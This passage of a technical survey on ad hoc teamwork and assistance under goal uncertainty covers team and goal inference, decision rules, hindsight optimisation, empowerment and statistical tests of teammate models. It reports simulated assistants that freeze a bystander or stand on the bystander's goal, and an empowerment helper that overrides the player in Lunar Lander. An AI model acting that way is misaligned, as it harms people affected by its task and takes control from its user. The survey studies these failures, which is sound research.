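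At every step, this shortcut returned the same top hypothesis as an exhaustive search, and its final top ten was also the same. By the last step, the observer had to assemble 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million. But the total running time fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 2.9, because the observer still had to calculate many of the individual scores.

Thomas and colleagues tested five recordings at each of four noise levels, and by the end of all 20, the observer had identified the right teams and goals. It identified the right teams after 1.6 steps on average, but it didn't have both teams and goals right until 6.4 of 7.0 steps without noise, and 7.2 of 8.4 at the highest noise level. A helper that waited for both would have had about one step or less to help. These figures may be optimistic because they record when the right answer first ranked highest, whether or not it stayed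 there. The score also penalises goals that the finished towers don't satisfy, but a helper couldn't have used this evidence because it is available only after the agents finish.

The teams were probably so easy to find because their workspaces were separate. If an agent moves a block that its supposed team couldn't be using, the score assigns that move a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so touching a single block can almost settle which team an agent belongs to. The evidence would be much weaker for people who share a workshop and its tools.

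The goals were slow to emerge partly because a team's first blocks fit many possible towers, which no method can avoid. After a team puts a second block on the bottom one, the tower may be complete, or the team may add one or two of the remaining five blocks, which leaves 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 possible towers. But a helper may not need to know the exact tower. If it knows early who is working together, it can go to the right workspace, and several possible towers may need the same next block. Thomas and colleagues did not measure how early such partial answers would have been good enough.

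### Goals that overlap only in part

So far, the newcomer has wanted whatever its team wants. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) instead gave the agent its own goals, which its teammate may not share. Their example is sharing travel with a friend, which makes sense only if you are both going the same way. Some goals need two agents, while others are less valuable but can be achieved alone. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and can either achieve it alone or expect the teammate to want it too.

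The tests cover three conditions: the teammate shares all of the agent's goals (full overlap), some of them (partial overlap) or none (no overlap). Taylor-Davies and colleagues look for three errors:

- The agent pursues a goal that brings it no reward.
- It pursues a joint goal that the teammate doesn't share, so the help it needs never comes.
- It settles for a goal it can reach alone when a more valuable joint goal is available.

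In the reaching task, two agents move around a small grid. Each corner is worth either 1 or 0 to each agent, and an agent earns that reward only if both agents go to the same corner. The centre is worth 0.2, which an agent can earn alone. An agent can't move again once it reaches any of these cells, so it can't correct a wrong choice.

When the goals did not overlap, all the trained agents sometimes went to a corner where their partner had no reason to join them. The worst, trained with PPO, chose the right cell less than 30% of the time. A corner gives five times the reward of the centre, so going there is worthwhile if the partner has more than a 20% chance of coming. But these agents had little reason to take that chance, because they could infer the partner's goals from a noisy signal they received. At the noise level used, rounding each number in the signal to 0 or 1 gives the right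 answer about 99% of the time. The agents seem not to have learned to use this information properly. When goals did overlap, they pursued joint goals less often than the best policy would, though their rewards were still close to those of an agent that knew everyone's goals.

The other test was a version of level-based foraging with apples, oranges and plums, some of which need two agents to collect. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, uses imitation to learn how to reach goals and reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose. It chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time in every condition, while the three methods they compared it with made all three kinds of error. But GRILL was slightly more likely than the others to settle for fruit it could collect alone.

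A second version of GRILL also learns to predict the teammate's actions. In the foraging task, this raised the average reward by 5.5% when the signal of the teammate's goals was clear, by 95.2% when it was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no signal. In the reaching task, it made no noticeable difference. Modelling a teammate therefore seems most useful when the agent has no more direct way to learn the teammate's goals. These are relative gains, so the 142.6% partly reflects how badly the simpler version did without the signal. The extra network predicts actions, and as the computer-parts game illustrated earlier, success at that doesn't show that it identified the teammate's goals.

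### What do "we" want?

An agent in the reaching task works out what it should do, given what its partner wants. In *team reasoning*, a theory developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden, Natalie Gold and others, a member instead asks what "we" should do, and then does their part.

Suppose two people have to lift a crate together but can't talk to each other. They can choose a crate worth 10 at the north door or one worth 1 at the south door. If one of them asks "What should I do?", the answer is to go wherever the other is going, which doesn't tell them which door to choose. If they ask "What should we do?", the answer is clearly to meet at the north door. But this question only makes sense to someone who knows who "we" are and what we are trying to achieve, and an ad hoc agent may know neither.

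The "Imagined We" model describes how members could work out the objective together. *Exploring an Imagined "We" in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) bases its version on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that people can commit to a goal as a single body. Each member imagines that one mind controls the whole group, and has a belief about what that mind wants. At every step, the member picks a goal at random, weighted by that belief, plans what everyone should do to reach it, and carries out their own part. They then observe what everyone did and update their belief by Bayes' rule.

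For example, two hunters might have to choose between stags A and B, which start out equally probable, with the same softmax values as before. If they move towards different stags, their actions fit both goals equally well and the belief in A stays at 50%. If both happen to move towards A, the odds for A become e² = 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Both hunters then choose A again with a probability of 0.88² = 78%, so the belief usually strengthens further. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, which presents an earlier version of the model, describes this as converging on a joint intention from randomness.

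Neither stag is the right answer at the start, whereas the teammates in earlier sections already had a task. The hunters acquire a shared task by converging on one stag, so it doesn't matter that their own moves produced the evidence. In the library, the same kind of feedback led to a self-confirming error because the librarian already had a task. An Imagined We agent could make that error too, since it counts its own actions as evidence of what "we" want. If several teammates clearly pursue their task, their actions should outweigh the agent's own, but the error is more likely with a single teammate who accommodates the agent.

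Tang and colleagues compared the Imagined We model with 11 groups of three people playing a hunting game without communication. The stags were faster than the hunters, so it helped hunters to chase the same one. The comparison also included simulated hunters that learned from a shared reward, without any representation of a joint goal. With one stag, these hunters and the Imagined We hunters used the same policy, so any differences with more stags came from how they handled the choice of which to chase.

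As the number of stags rose from one to four, the reward-sharing hunters caught less and less, although they had trained separately for each number. The Imagined We hunters did about equally well with any number, and people did best with four. The evidence that a shared goal explains the difference is less consistent. With two stags, the reward-sharing hunters spread their catches most evenly between the stags, as expected. With four, their catches were the least evenly spread according to the reported statistics, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that these hunters were less consistent in their goals.

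In a further test, a simulated hunter replaced one person in the recorded games. The distribution of catches stayed closer to the original when the replacement was an Imagined We hunter. The test resembles a newcomer joining a human team, but the other hunters were recordings and couldn't respond to the replacement.

Each member only imagines the group's mind, so their versions of it can differ. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats communication as a way to align these versions. In its simulation, one agent knows which item the pair needs but can tell the other only its colour or its shape. If the word fits several items, the listener considers which of them it would make sense for the listener to fetch, since the speaker could get a nearby item without asking. In trials with nine items where asking for help was the best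 option, pairs that reasoned this way earned 71.5% of the highest possible score. Pairs that considered only who should fetch what earned 19.4%, and pairs whose listener considered only the meaning of the word earned 3.7%.

Treating a team as one mind is still a simplification. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) treats a person and a robot assistant this way, and acknowledges that the person then has no reason to tell the robot the plan, because both already share it.

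Tang and colleagues' model also assumes that the three hunters are always one team, whereas people may sometimes have left two hunters to control one stag while the third went after another. Tang and colleagues suggest that this flexibility is one reason people did so well with four stags. Thomas and colleagues' observer does infer who belongs together, but it only watches. The newcomer in the workshop would have to infer the groups while already working, and its choice of whom to help would change those groups.

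## How should an agent act before it knows the task?

An agent that has to start work before it knows the task can bet on one task or do something that helps under several. Suppose a robot joins a warehouse team that is moving boxes either to the north bay (task A) or to the south bay (task B). Carrying a box to the right bay earns the team 10. Carrying it to the wrong bay loses 8, because somebody has to bring it back. The robot can also tape boxes shut, which earns 4 under either task. If p is its belief in A, the expected value of committing to A is

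10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8.

This is more than 4 only if p is above two thirds. By the same calculation, committing to B is best if p is below one third. If p is between one third and two thirds, the robot should tape boxes.

### Four rules for the same decision

The simplest rule is to act as if the most likely task were the true one. Under this rule, the robot carries boxes north whenever its belief in A is above 50%, so it acts the same at 51% as at 99%. Ribeiro and colleagues describe PLASTIC as working this way.

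ATPO instead picks a task's policy at random, with probability equal to its belief in that task. A robot with a 60% belief in the north bay goes north 60% of the time and south 40%, so it picks the right bay with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. It never tapes a box, because taping isn't the best action under either task, so neither stored policy selects it.

A robot that maximises expected value follows the two-thirds threshold. It uses the same belief but also accounts for how bad a mistake would be.

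Under the last rule, the robot chooses the action whose largest possible *regret* is smallest. An action's regret under a task is how much less it earns than the best action for that task. Taping has a regret of 6 under both tasks, while carrying has a regret of 0 if the bay is right and 18 if it is wrong. The robot therefore tapes boxes whatever it believes about the task.

The table shows what each rule earns per decision on average.

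| Rule | Believes 60%, right 60% of the time | Believes 90%, right 90% of the time | Believes 90%, right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest task | 2.8 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Draw in proportion to belief | 1.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest expected value | 4.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Smallest largest regret | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In every column, drawing a task at random does worse than acting on the most likely one. Random draws may still be useful over many rounds if trying a task produces evidence about it, because the agent will occasionally test a task it considers unlikely.

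ATPO could use either of the last two rules with little extra work, because the agent can calculate each action's loss under each task while it runs. Ribeiro and colleagues define this loss as the future reward the action gives up, and they use it in their theoretical bound but not to choose actions. If the agent were certain to know the task by the next step, it would maximise expected value by choosing the action with the smallest average loss, weighted by its belief in each task. To minimise its largest regret, it would choose the action whose largest loss across tasks is smallest.

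The last column shows what happens when the belief is wrong. The robot that maximises expected value expects to earn 8.2 but earns 2.8. Taping would have earned it 4, so it loses 1.2 per decision through overconfidence. The rule doesn't protect against this, because it takes the belief as given. But a wrong belief does harm only if it changes the decision. For example, if the robot believes the probability is 90% and the true frequency is 70%, going north is still the best choice.

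The regret rule avoids this problem by ignoring the belief, but it depends heavily on which tasks are on the list. Suppose there is a third task, C, under which the boxes must stay open for an inspection at either bay. Carrying a box to either bay then earns 5, and taping it shut loses 15. If C is the real task but isn't on the list, the apparently cautious robot tapes boxes and loses 15 each time. If the designer adds C to the list, taping has a regret of 20 under C, which is more than 18. A robot that must pick a single action then stops taping and carries boxes to one of the bays, even if C almost never happens. Expected value is less sensitive to adding a task like C. With beliefs of 60% in A, 39% in B and 1% in C, taping is still worth more than going north (3.8 compared with 2.9).

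### Assistance with a hidden goal

A real helper makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it can learn and do later. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published in 2007 and extended in 2014, treats this as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. The assistant watches what the person does, updates its belief about the goal, and chooses actions that minimise the total effort of reaching it.

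Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action in such a problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. Nobody knows a fast method that solves all problems of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But Fern and colleagues argue that short-sighted rules are good enough in many domains. They tested assistants with human participants in two game-like environments, and also in a program that helps people find folders on a computer. They report that the assistants substantially reduced people's effort in all three, with only modest computation.

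Short-sighted rules work best when wrong help does little harm. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, study a restricted problem in which the person accepts the assistant's action if it is helpful and can easily ignore it otherwise. This fits a program that suggests a folder, but not a robot that has already carried off the box. If the assumption did hold in the warehouse, going to the wrong bay would earn 0 instead of losing 8. Committing to the likelier task would then be worth at least 5, more than taping is worth at any belief, so the robot could act on its best guess.

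*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes assistance as a game between two players. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) summarises this *assistance game* as a person and an agent working together to maximise a shared reward that depends on something only the person knows. This is close to ad hoc teamwork with a single teammate. Because the two share a reward, the person may have a reason to choose actions that make the goal clear, even if those actions make slightly less progress on the task. A helper that expects this can learn more from each action, but it will infer too much from the actions of a person who is simply doing the task.

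### What is information worth?

Suppose the robot has ten decisions to make and its belief in A is 60%. It is too busy to see its teammate while it carries or tapes boxes, but it can pause for one decision to watch where the teammate goes. Pausing costs 1 and reveals the task for certain. (Asking the teammate would be another way to get this information, which the next section covers.)

The robot earns 40 if it tapes boxes throughout, and −1 + 9 × 10 = 89 if it pauses once and then carries nine boxes to the right bay. Full POMDP planning finds the second plan because it calculates how each action will change the robot's later beliefs.

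A cheaper method is *hindsight optimisation*, also called QMDP. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use it to help a person control a robot arm. The method calculates how good each action would be if the agent knew the goal, and averages the results by belief:

value of an action = Σ belief in goal g × value of the action if the goal is g.

The value for each goal is calculated as if the agent will act perfectly for that goal from the next step on. In effect, the agent assumes that it is about to learn the goal whatever it does now, so it never gives up expected reward to gain information.

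In the warehouse, the method values taping at 4 + 90 = 94 and pausing at −1 + 90 = 89, so the robot tapes a box. This teaches it nothing about the task, so at the next decision taping wins by the same margin, 84 to 79. The robot ends up with 40 because the method assumes at every step that the robot will know the task one step later. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) notes that the method gives a lower bound on the true future cost because it assumes the best case.

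But if the robot could see its teammate while taping, the estimate of 94 would be right and pausing would waste 5. Javdani and colleagues think their setting is like this, because a person steering a robot arm constantly provides evidence. The method also never works against the person just to see how they react, which would probably annoy them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a case where the approximation is exact. If the person and the robot can each work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, a single action by the person reveals the goal.

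*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) applies the same approximation to an assistant that also receives instructions in words. The assistant infers possible goals and plans from the instructions and the actions it observes, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across those goals and plans.

### Helping towards several goals at once

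Before the work of Javdani and colleagues, many shared-control systems predicted the likeliest goal and helped with it, often more strongly as the prediction became more certain. With hindsight optimisation, the robot arm can help before one goal is clearly the likeliest. If three objects are in front of the arm, moving forward brings it closer to all of them, just as taping boxes is useful for both bays.

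When no movement helps with every goal, the amount of help depends on the belief. Take a simplified case in which the hand is midway between an object on the left and one on the right, and the person isn't pushing the joystick. Let p be the belief in the left object. Moving left by a distance a brings the hand closer to its goal by a if the guess is right and takes it further away by a if it is wrong. If overriding the person costs a², the expected benefit is

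pa − (1 − p)a − a² = (2p − 1)a − a²,

which is highest when a = (2p − 1) ÷ 2. The arm stays still at 50%, moves by 0.25 at 75%, and by 0.5 when it is certain.

The newcomer in the library treated the effects of its own guess as evidence for that guess. Javdani and colleagues avoided this mistake by updating the belief only from the person's joystick inputs, not from the arm's movement.

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They picked up each object once with hindsight optimisation and once with a system that predicted one goal and blended its help with their commands. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimisation.

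However, participants did not like hindsight optimisation better than blending. Asked whether they would like to use each method, they gave hindsight optimisation an average of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and blending 4.9. Asked directly which they preferred, they gave an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). Neither result was statistically significant, but both went against the researchers' prediction. One participant said they were a little faster with the new method but disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own".

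Some people who preferred the system let the arm move mostly on its own and only corrected its direction, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it. The model assumes that people ignore the assistance when they choose their inputs, which was clearly wrong for the first group.

The study doesn't isolate the benefit of considering several goals. The blending system gave no help until the hand was fairly close to an object, whereas the other helped from the start. Helping earlier may therefore explain some of the time saved and some of the dislike.

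### Why keep options open?

Some actions make it impossible to do the right thing later. Suppose the robot will learn the task right after its next decision and then has ten more decisions, each worth 10 if it can still do the task. If carrying a box to the wrong bay also ruins all ten of these, committing to A is best only if

18p − 8 + 100p > 4 + 100,

so p has to be above 112 ÷ 118 = 95%, instead of two thirds.

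*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a general version of this problem, an assistance game in which the agent learns the true reward after some time. It shows that the solution balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. This approach still requires a list of possible rewards. It also assumes that the person can eventually communicate the whole reward function in a single turn, but a teammate may not explain anything.

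Du and colleagues removed the list of goals altogether. Their helper tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much their actions can affect what happens later. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the person's actions and the resulting situation:

empowerment = max I(actions; final situation).

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If the effects of actions are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight places has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an obstacle leaves only two places within reach, empowerment falls to 1 bit. A helper that removes the obstacle restores the other two bits without knowing where the person wants to go.

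In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers that the person wants door B, it opens only B, whereas a robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

### When does empowerment beat a guess?

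Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The helper can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
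| Infers it from two goals, including the true one | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it from two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it from all free cells | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

With a short and correct list, inferring the goal was clearly better and took about half as long as empowerment when the person started in the centre. When the list was wrong or very long, the helper often failed. The low step counts in those rows are misleading because they leave out the failures.

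In most of these failures, the helper moved a block onto the true goal, and the person then waited next to the block. Waiting gave the helper no new evidence, so nothing changed until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. A better teammate model might have recognised that a person standing next to a block probably wants to get past it, so the result reflects this particular helper as much as goal inference in general. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would also have solved the problem by making the helper move the block, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

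In another test of empowerment, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A program that couldn't see the flags helped them steer. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the program used a rough substitute, the spread of the lander's final positions across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this program and 17% with one trained without the empowerment term. The program helped mainly by keeping the lander slow and steady, which made it easier to steer. The comparison didn't include a program that explicitly infers the landing site.

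In the same experiments, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the program overrode the player and made the lander hover. A lander can reach many places from the air but not from the ground, so a helper that only keeps options open may stop a person from finishing anything.

### Later criticism

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) repeated the grid test with more blocks. Du and colleagues' method worked on the original two-block version, but on the moderately and very complex versions it did worse than a helper that moved at random. In three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, the method scored 36.7, 5.7 and 5.1, while a random helper scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The paper describes this as no better than random, but in two of the kitchens the method did far worse.

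The paper's own method scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. It measures how much the person's actions influence later events given how they actually behave, whereas Du and colleagues' method counts every situation the person could reach. A cook who could reach an empty corner but never goes there gains little from having it cleared. To learn this influence, the helper must see the person's actions and practise with them by trial and error, so the method is less suitable for strangers. These tests used only simulated people.

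The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people achieve. One assumption is that their goals are spread evenly over all possible situations. The guarantee therefore applies to an average over many goals, and a particular person's goal may still require giving up options. The paper gives the example of a family that has fewer places to go on holiday after deciding to have a child, which isn't a reason for a helper to discourage them.

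### Whose options?

Helping one teammate may get in the way of another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. It compared an assistant that increases the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

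| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two assistants differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on one goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so it freezes the bystander when it can. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for such interference and has less reason to prevent it.

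Some of these figures are harder to interpret because they compare the assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves the box where it is because moving it wouldn't help the user. A random assistant sometimes frees the bystander, so leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment. In other layouts, the assistant does more direct harm, for instance by standing on the bystander's goal.

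In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. An ad hoc agent must also choose whom to help when two teammates need the same workbench, and it can't tell whose work matters more unless it knows the task.

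### Guarantees from past data

Before an agent joins a team, its designer may want assurance that it will behave acceptably. Seldonian methods let the designer define undesirable behaviour and specify how much risk of it is acceptable. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to choosing a policy for an ad hoc agent.

The method starts with recordings of earlier episodes, several candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. It uses some of the recordings to estimate how the environment works and which type each teammate is. It uses the rest to estimate how each candidate would have performed, giving more weight to episodes in which the candidate would probably have taken the recorded actions. For each requirement, such as how often the agents should agree, it calculates a cautious lower estimate. It returns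 the candidate with the highest expected reward among those whose estimates meet every requirement, or "No Solution" if none does.

With a risk level of 5%, the probability of returning a policy that breaks the requirement is at most 5%. The guarantee applies to the policy's average result over many episodes, so it doesn't rule out a bad result in any single one. It also assumes that the teammates behave as they did in the recordings and don't react to the agent's policy. Misidentifying a teammate's type makes the estimates less precise but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, as long as the designers know which policies the agent followed in the recordings.

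Zorzi and colleagues give the algorithm the reward function, which defines the task, so their method handles uncertainty about teammates but not about the task. If the team changed its task, the teammates would probably behave differently from the recordings, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The method also needs a lot of data. In a two-player version of blackjack, it started returning policies only with about 5,000 recorded episodes. In level-based foraging with 10,000 episodes, it returned one about 75% of the time when it used the less strict of two statistical bounds. That bound relies on an approximation, and with very little data in blackjack, the method occasionally returned a bad policy when using it, but not when using the stricter bound. In a simpler coordination game, choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward, without any check, produced an unacceptable policy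 10% to 25% of the time.

The same idea could apply to unknown tasks if the recordings covered many teams. Suppose 60% of past warehouse teams were doing task A, and the robot must earn more than 0 on average. Always going north earns 2.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so about 27 typical records would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the average is above 0. The policy would pass even though it loses 8 per box with 40% of teams. Setting a separate requirement for each task would exclude it, but only if those requirements covered a task on which it loses.

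### What caution costs

Each box the robot tapes instead of carrying loses the team 6 if its first guess is right and saves 12 if the guess is wrong. Caution therefore helps only if the guess is wrong at least half as often as it is right, which gives the threshold of two thirds. In Du and colleagues' grid, caution added about two steps for the person in the centre whenever a short, correct list of goals was available.

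Shared work also runs out, since the robot can tape each box only once. If the only alternative is to stand still and earn 0, committing has the higher expected value even at 50%, because 18 × 0.5 − 8 = 1. Under the regret rule, however, the robot stands still for as long as both tasks remain on its list, because standing still has a regret of 10 and going to the wrong bay has a regret of 18. The PPO assistant in the AssistanceZero experiments also learned to do almost nothing, though in its case because it had lost points for misplaced blocks.

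Standing still can be worthwhile if the robot learns something from it. With ten decisions left and even odds, committing immediately and never learning the task earns 10 on average, while waiting for one decision and then knowing the task earns 90. Waiting is still better than committing immediately even if there is only a 10% chance that it reveals the task. If the robot learns nothing, it can commit to one bay for the remaining nine decisions and earn 9 on average, so waiting earns 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 9 = 17.1 on average.

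## How can an agent notice and correct a mistaken inference?

An agent's confidence in a task is only relative to the other tasks on its list, so the agent can be 99% confident in one even when none of them fits its teammates' behaviour. To check whether any task fits, the agent has to compare what each one predicts with what its teammates did.

The agent that became 98% sure of task A after 55 moves to the left and 45 to the right could check whether A predicts roughly those counts. If A were true, 100 moves would include 60 to the left on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9. The observed 55 is only one standard deviation lower, so A passes the check, although the team was doing a third task. B predicts an average of 40 moves to the left, three standard deviations below the observed number, so B fails. If the teammate had moved left 95 times, the agent would have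 been even surer of A, but both tasks would have failed the check, A by seven standard deviations.

Small mismatches take much longer to detect. The teammate actually moves left 55% of the time, while A predicts 60%. With a test that wrongly rejects a true hypothesis 1% of the time, the agent would need about 640 moves to have an even chance of rejecting A, and the task may be finished by then.

### Testing a teammate model

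Counting moves is enough in this example because the proportion each task predicts never changes. Most teammate models make predictions that change at every step, depending on what has happened so far. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test for such models.

At every step, the agent draws a random action from the model it is testing, building a simulated record to compare with the real one. It scores how well each record matches the model's predictions. One score, for example, divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the most probable action. The agent also generates more simulated records, 50 in the main experiments, to learn how much such scores normally differ when the model is correct. It rejects the model if the real record's score is too unusual at a 1% significance level.

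The test rejects models less often than this level implies, because Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use a shortcut. They divide the height of a fitted curve at the observed difference by the curve's peak height, and reject the model if the ratio is below 0.01. On a normal curve, the ratio is that low only when the difference is about three standard deviations or more from the centre, which would happen with a correct model about 0.24% of the time.

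In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, the teammates followed random sequences of probabilities and ignored the agent. The agent tested the true model in half of the interactions and a wrong one in the other half. With most combinations of scores, it judged the model correctly at nearly every step, even with 20 possible actions. A score that only compared how often each action occurred did very badly at rejecting wrong models, because in the long run all these teammates used every action about equally often.

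The results were less consistent in 78 simple games with teammates who adapted to the agent. The test generally accepted correct models but was less reliable at rejecting wrong ones, because the agent did not try to provoke behaviour that would expose them. For instance, while the agent keeps cooperating, a teammate who would stop only if the agent did looks exactly like one who always cooperates. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the agent act at random, it saw more varied responses and detected wrong models more often, but a helper in the middle of a job can't usually act at random.

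Rejecting a model of a teammate also doesn't show which part of the model is wrong, because the agent may have the right task but the wrong idea of how its teammate does it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent that keeps rejecting its model could construct another one or fall back on a default, such as the plan with the best worst case.

### Learning less from unexplained behaviour

An agent can also measure how well its hypotheses explain a teammate's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers the rationality parameter β together with what the person wants. The robot infers a high β for a hypothesis that explains the person's behaviour well. If the behaviour looks like random noise under every hypothesis, the robot infers a low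 β for all of them, which suggests that the right hypothesis may be missing.

This would have helped the robot that assumed β = 2 and misread the hurried worker's three blue parts. If it had considered β = 0.5 and β = 2 equally likely, it would have given the true order a probability of 53% after those ten picks, instead of 0.5%, and 92% after 40 picks in the same proportions.

Bobu and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 possible weightings of three features, which were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weighting. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the three features covered, the robot had low confidence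 in every weighting.

However, a wrong explanation sometimes happened to fit. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered.

People can also push the arm to correct it while it is moving. The robot then needs an answer almost immediately, so it uses a quicker estimate:

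β = k ÷ (2λ × (effort² − smallest effort²)).

Here "effort" is how hard the person pushed, and "smallest effort" is how hard they would have needed to push to change the robot's known features by the same amount. The other two symbols are constants. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height, and a person twists the arm to hold the cup upright. This also lowers the cup slightly, but a gentle push downwards would have lowered it just as much. The robot therefore infers that the correction probably wasn't about height. It learns less from corrections that its known features are less likely to explain.

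In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot did not know about the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, a robot that could ignore corrections ended up with movements significantly closer to what people wanted than one that learned from every correction (p = 0.001). In the other tasks, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991). Participants also noticed less unintended learning in the robot that could ignore corrections, but did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

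Bobu and colleagues first had to calibrate the method with corrections from 12 other people, knowing for each correction whether the robot's features could explain it. They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a faulty list of hypotheses from a faulty model of the person. Adding hypotheses doesn't solve this, because it raises the chance that a wrong one fits.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person stop and ask once β is low under every hypothesis. They suggest that the robot could instead ignore the input and carry on if the person only corrects it occasionally. Carrying on seems risky for an ad hoc agent, since a teammate's unexplained behaviour may be the only sign that the agent has inferred the wrong task.

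### Keeping unlikely tasks alive

Noticing a mistake helps less if the true task's probability is already close to zero. PLASTIC–Model limits how much weight a hypothesis can lose at each step by multiplying its weight by

1 − 0.5 × (1 − probability it gave to the observed action).

With tasks A and B, a move to the left multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.7, and a move to the right does the reverse. After the 55 moves left and 45 right, the odds for A are (0.8 ÷ 0.7)^10 = 3.8 to 1, so the agent is 79% sure of A instead of 98%. But the limit only delays false certainty, because after 1,000 moves with the same split, the odds are about 630,000 to 1. The limit also makes the agent slower to become sure when it is right.

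An agent can also gradually forget old evidence. In the workshop, each action tripled the odds for whichever piece of furniture the builder was working on. If a teammate works on the table for 100 actions and then switches to the shelf, an agent using Bayes' rule needs another 100 actions to get back to even odds. An agent that also shrinks the logarithm of the odds by 10% before each update favours the shelf after seven actions.

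Forgetting reduces accuracy more when each observation is weak evidence about the task. If A were the task in the earlier example, an agent that forgot at this rate would give A odds of around 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%, however long it watched.

The agent can also allow for task changes in its model, as Baker and colleagues did in their version with changing goals. If the agent in the workshop assumes a 1% chance that the task changes before each action, it can still become 99.5% sure of the table and needs only four actions to favour the shelf after the switch. This approach can also raise a task's probability from exactly zero, which shrinking the odds can't do. None of these methods can identify a task that isn't on the agent's list.

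### A catch-all hypothesis

A *catch-all hypothesis* stands for every task that the agent hasn't listed. It needs predictions of its own, and the simplest is that all actions are equally likely. If A, B and this catch-all have equal prior probabilities, the 55 moves left and 45 right give

odds for A against the catch-all = (0.6 ÷ 0.5)^55 × (0.4 ÷ 0.5)^45 = 0.986

odds for B against the catch-all = (0.4 ÷ 0.5)^55 × (0.6 ÷ 0.5)^45 = 0.017.

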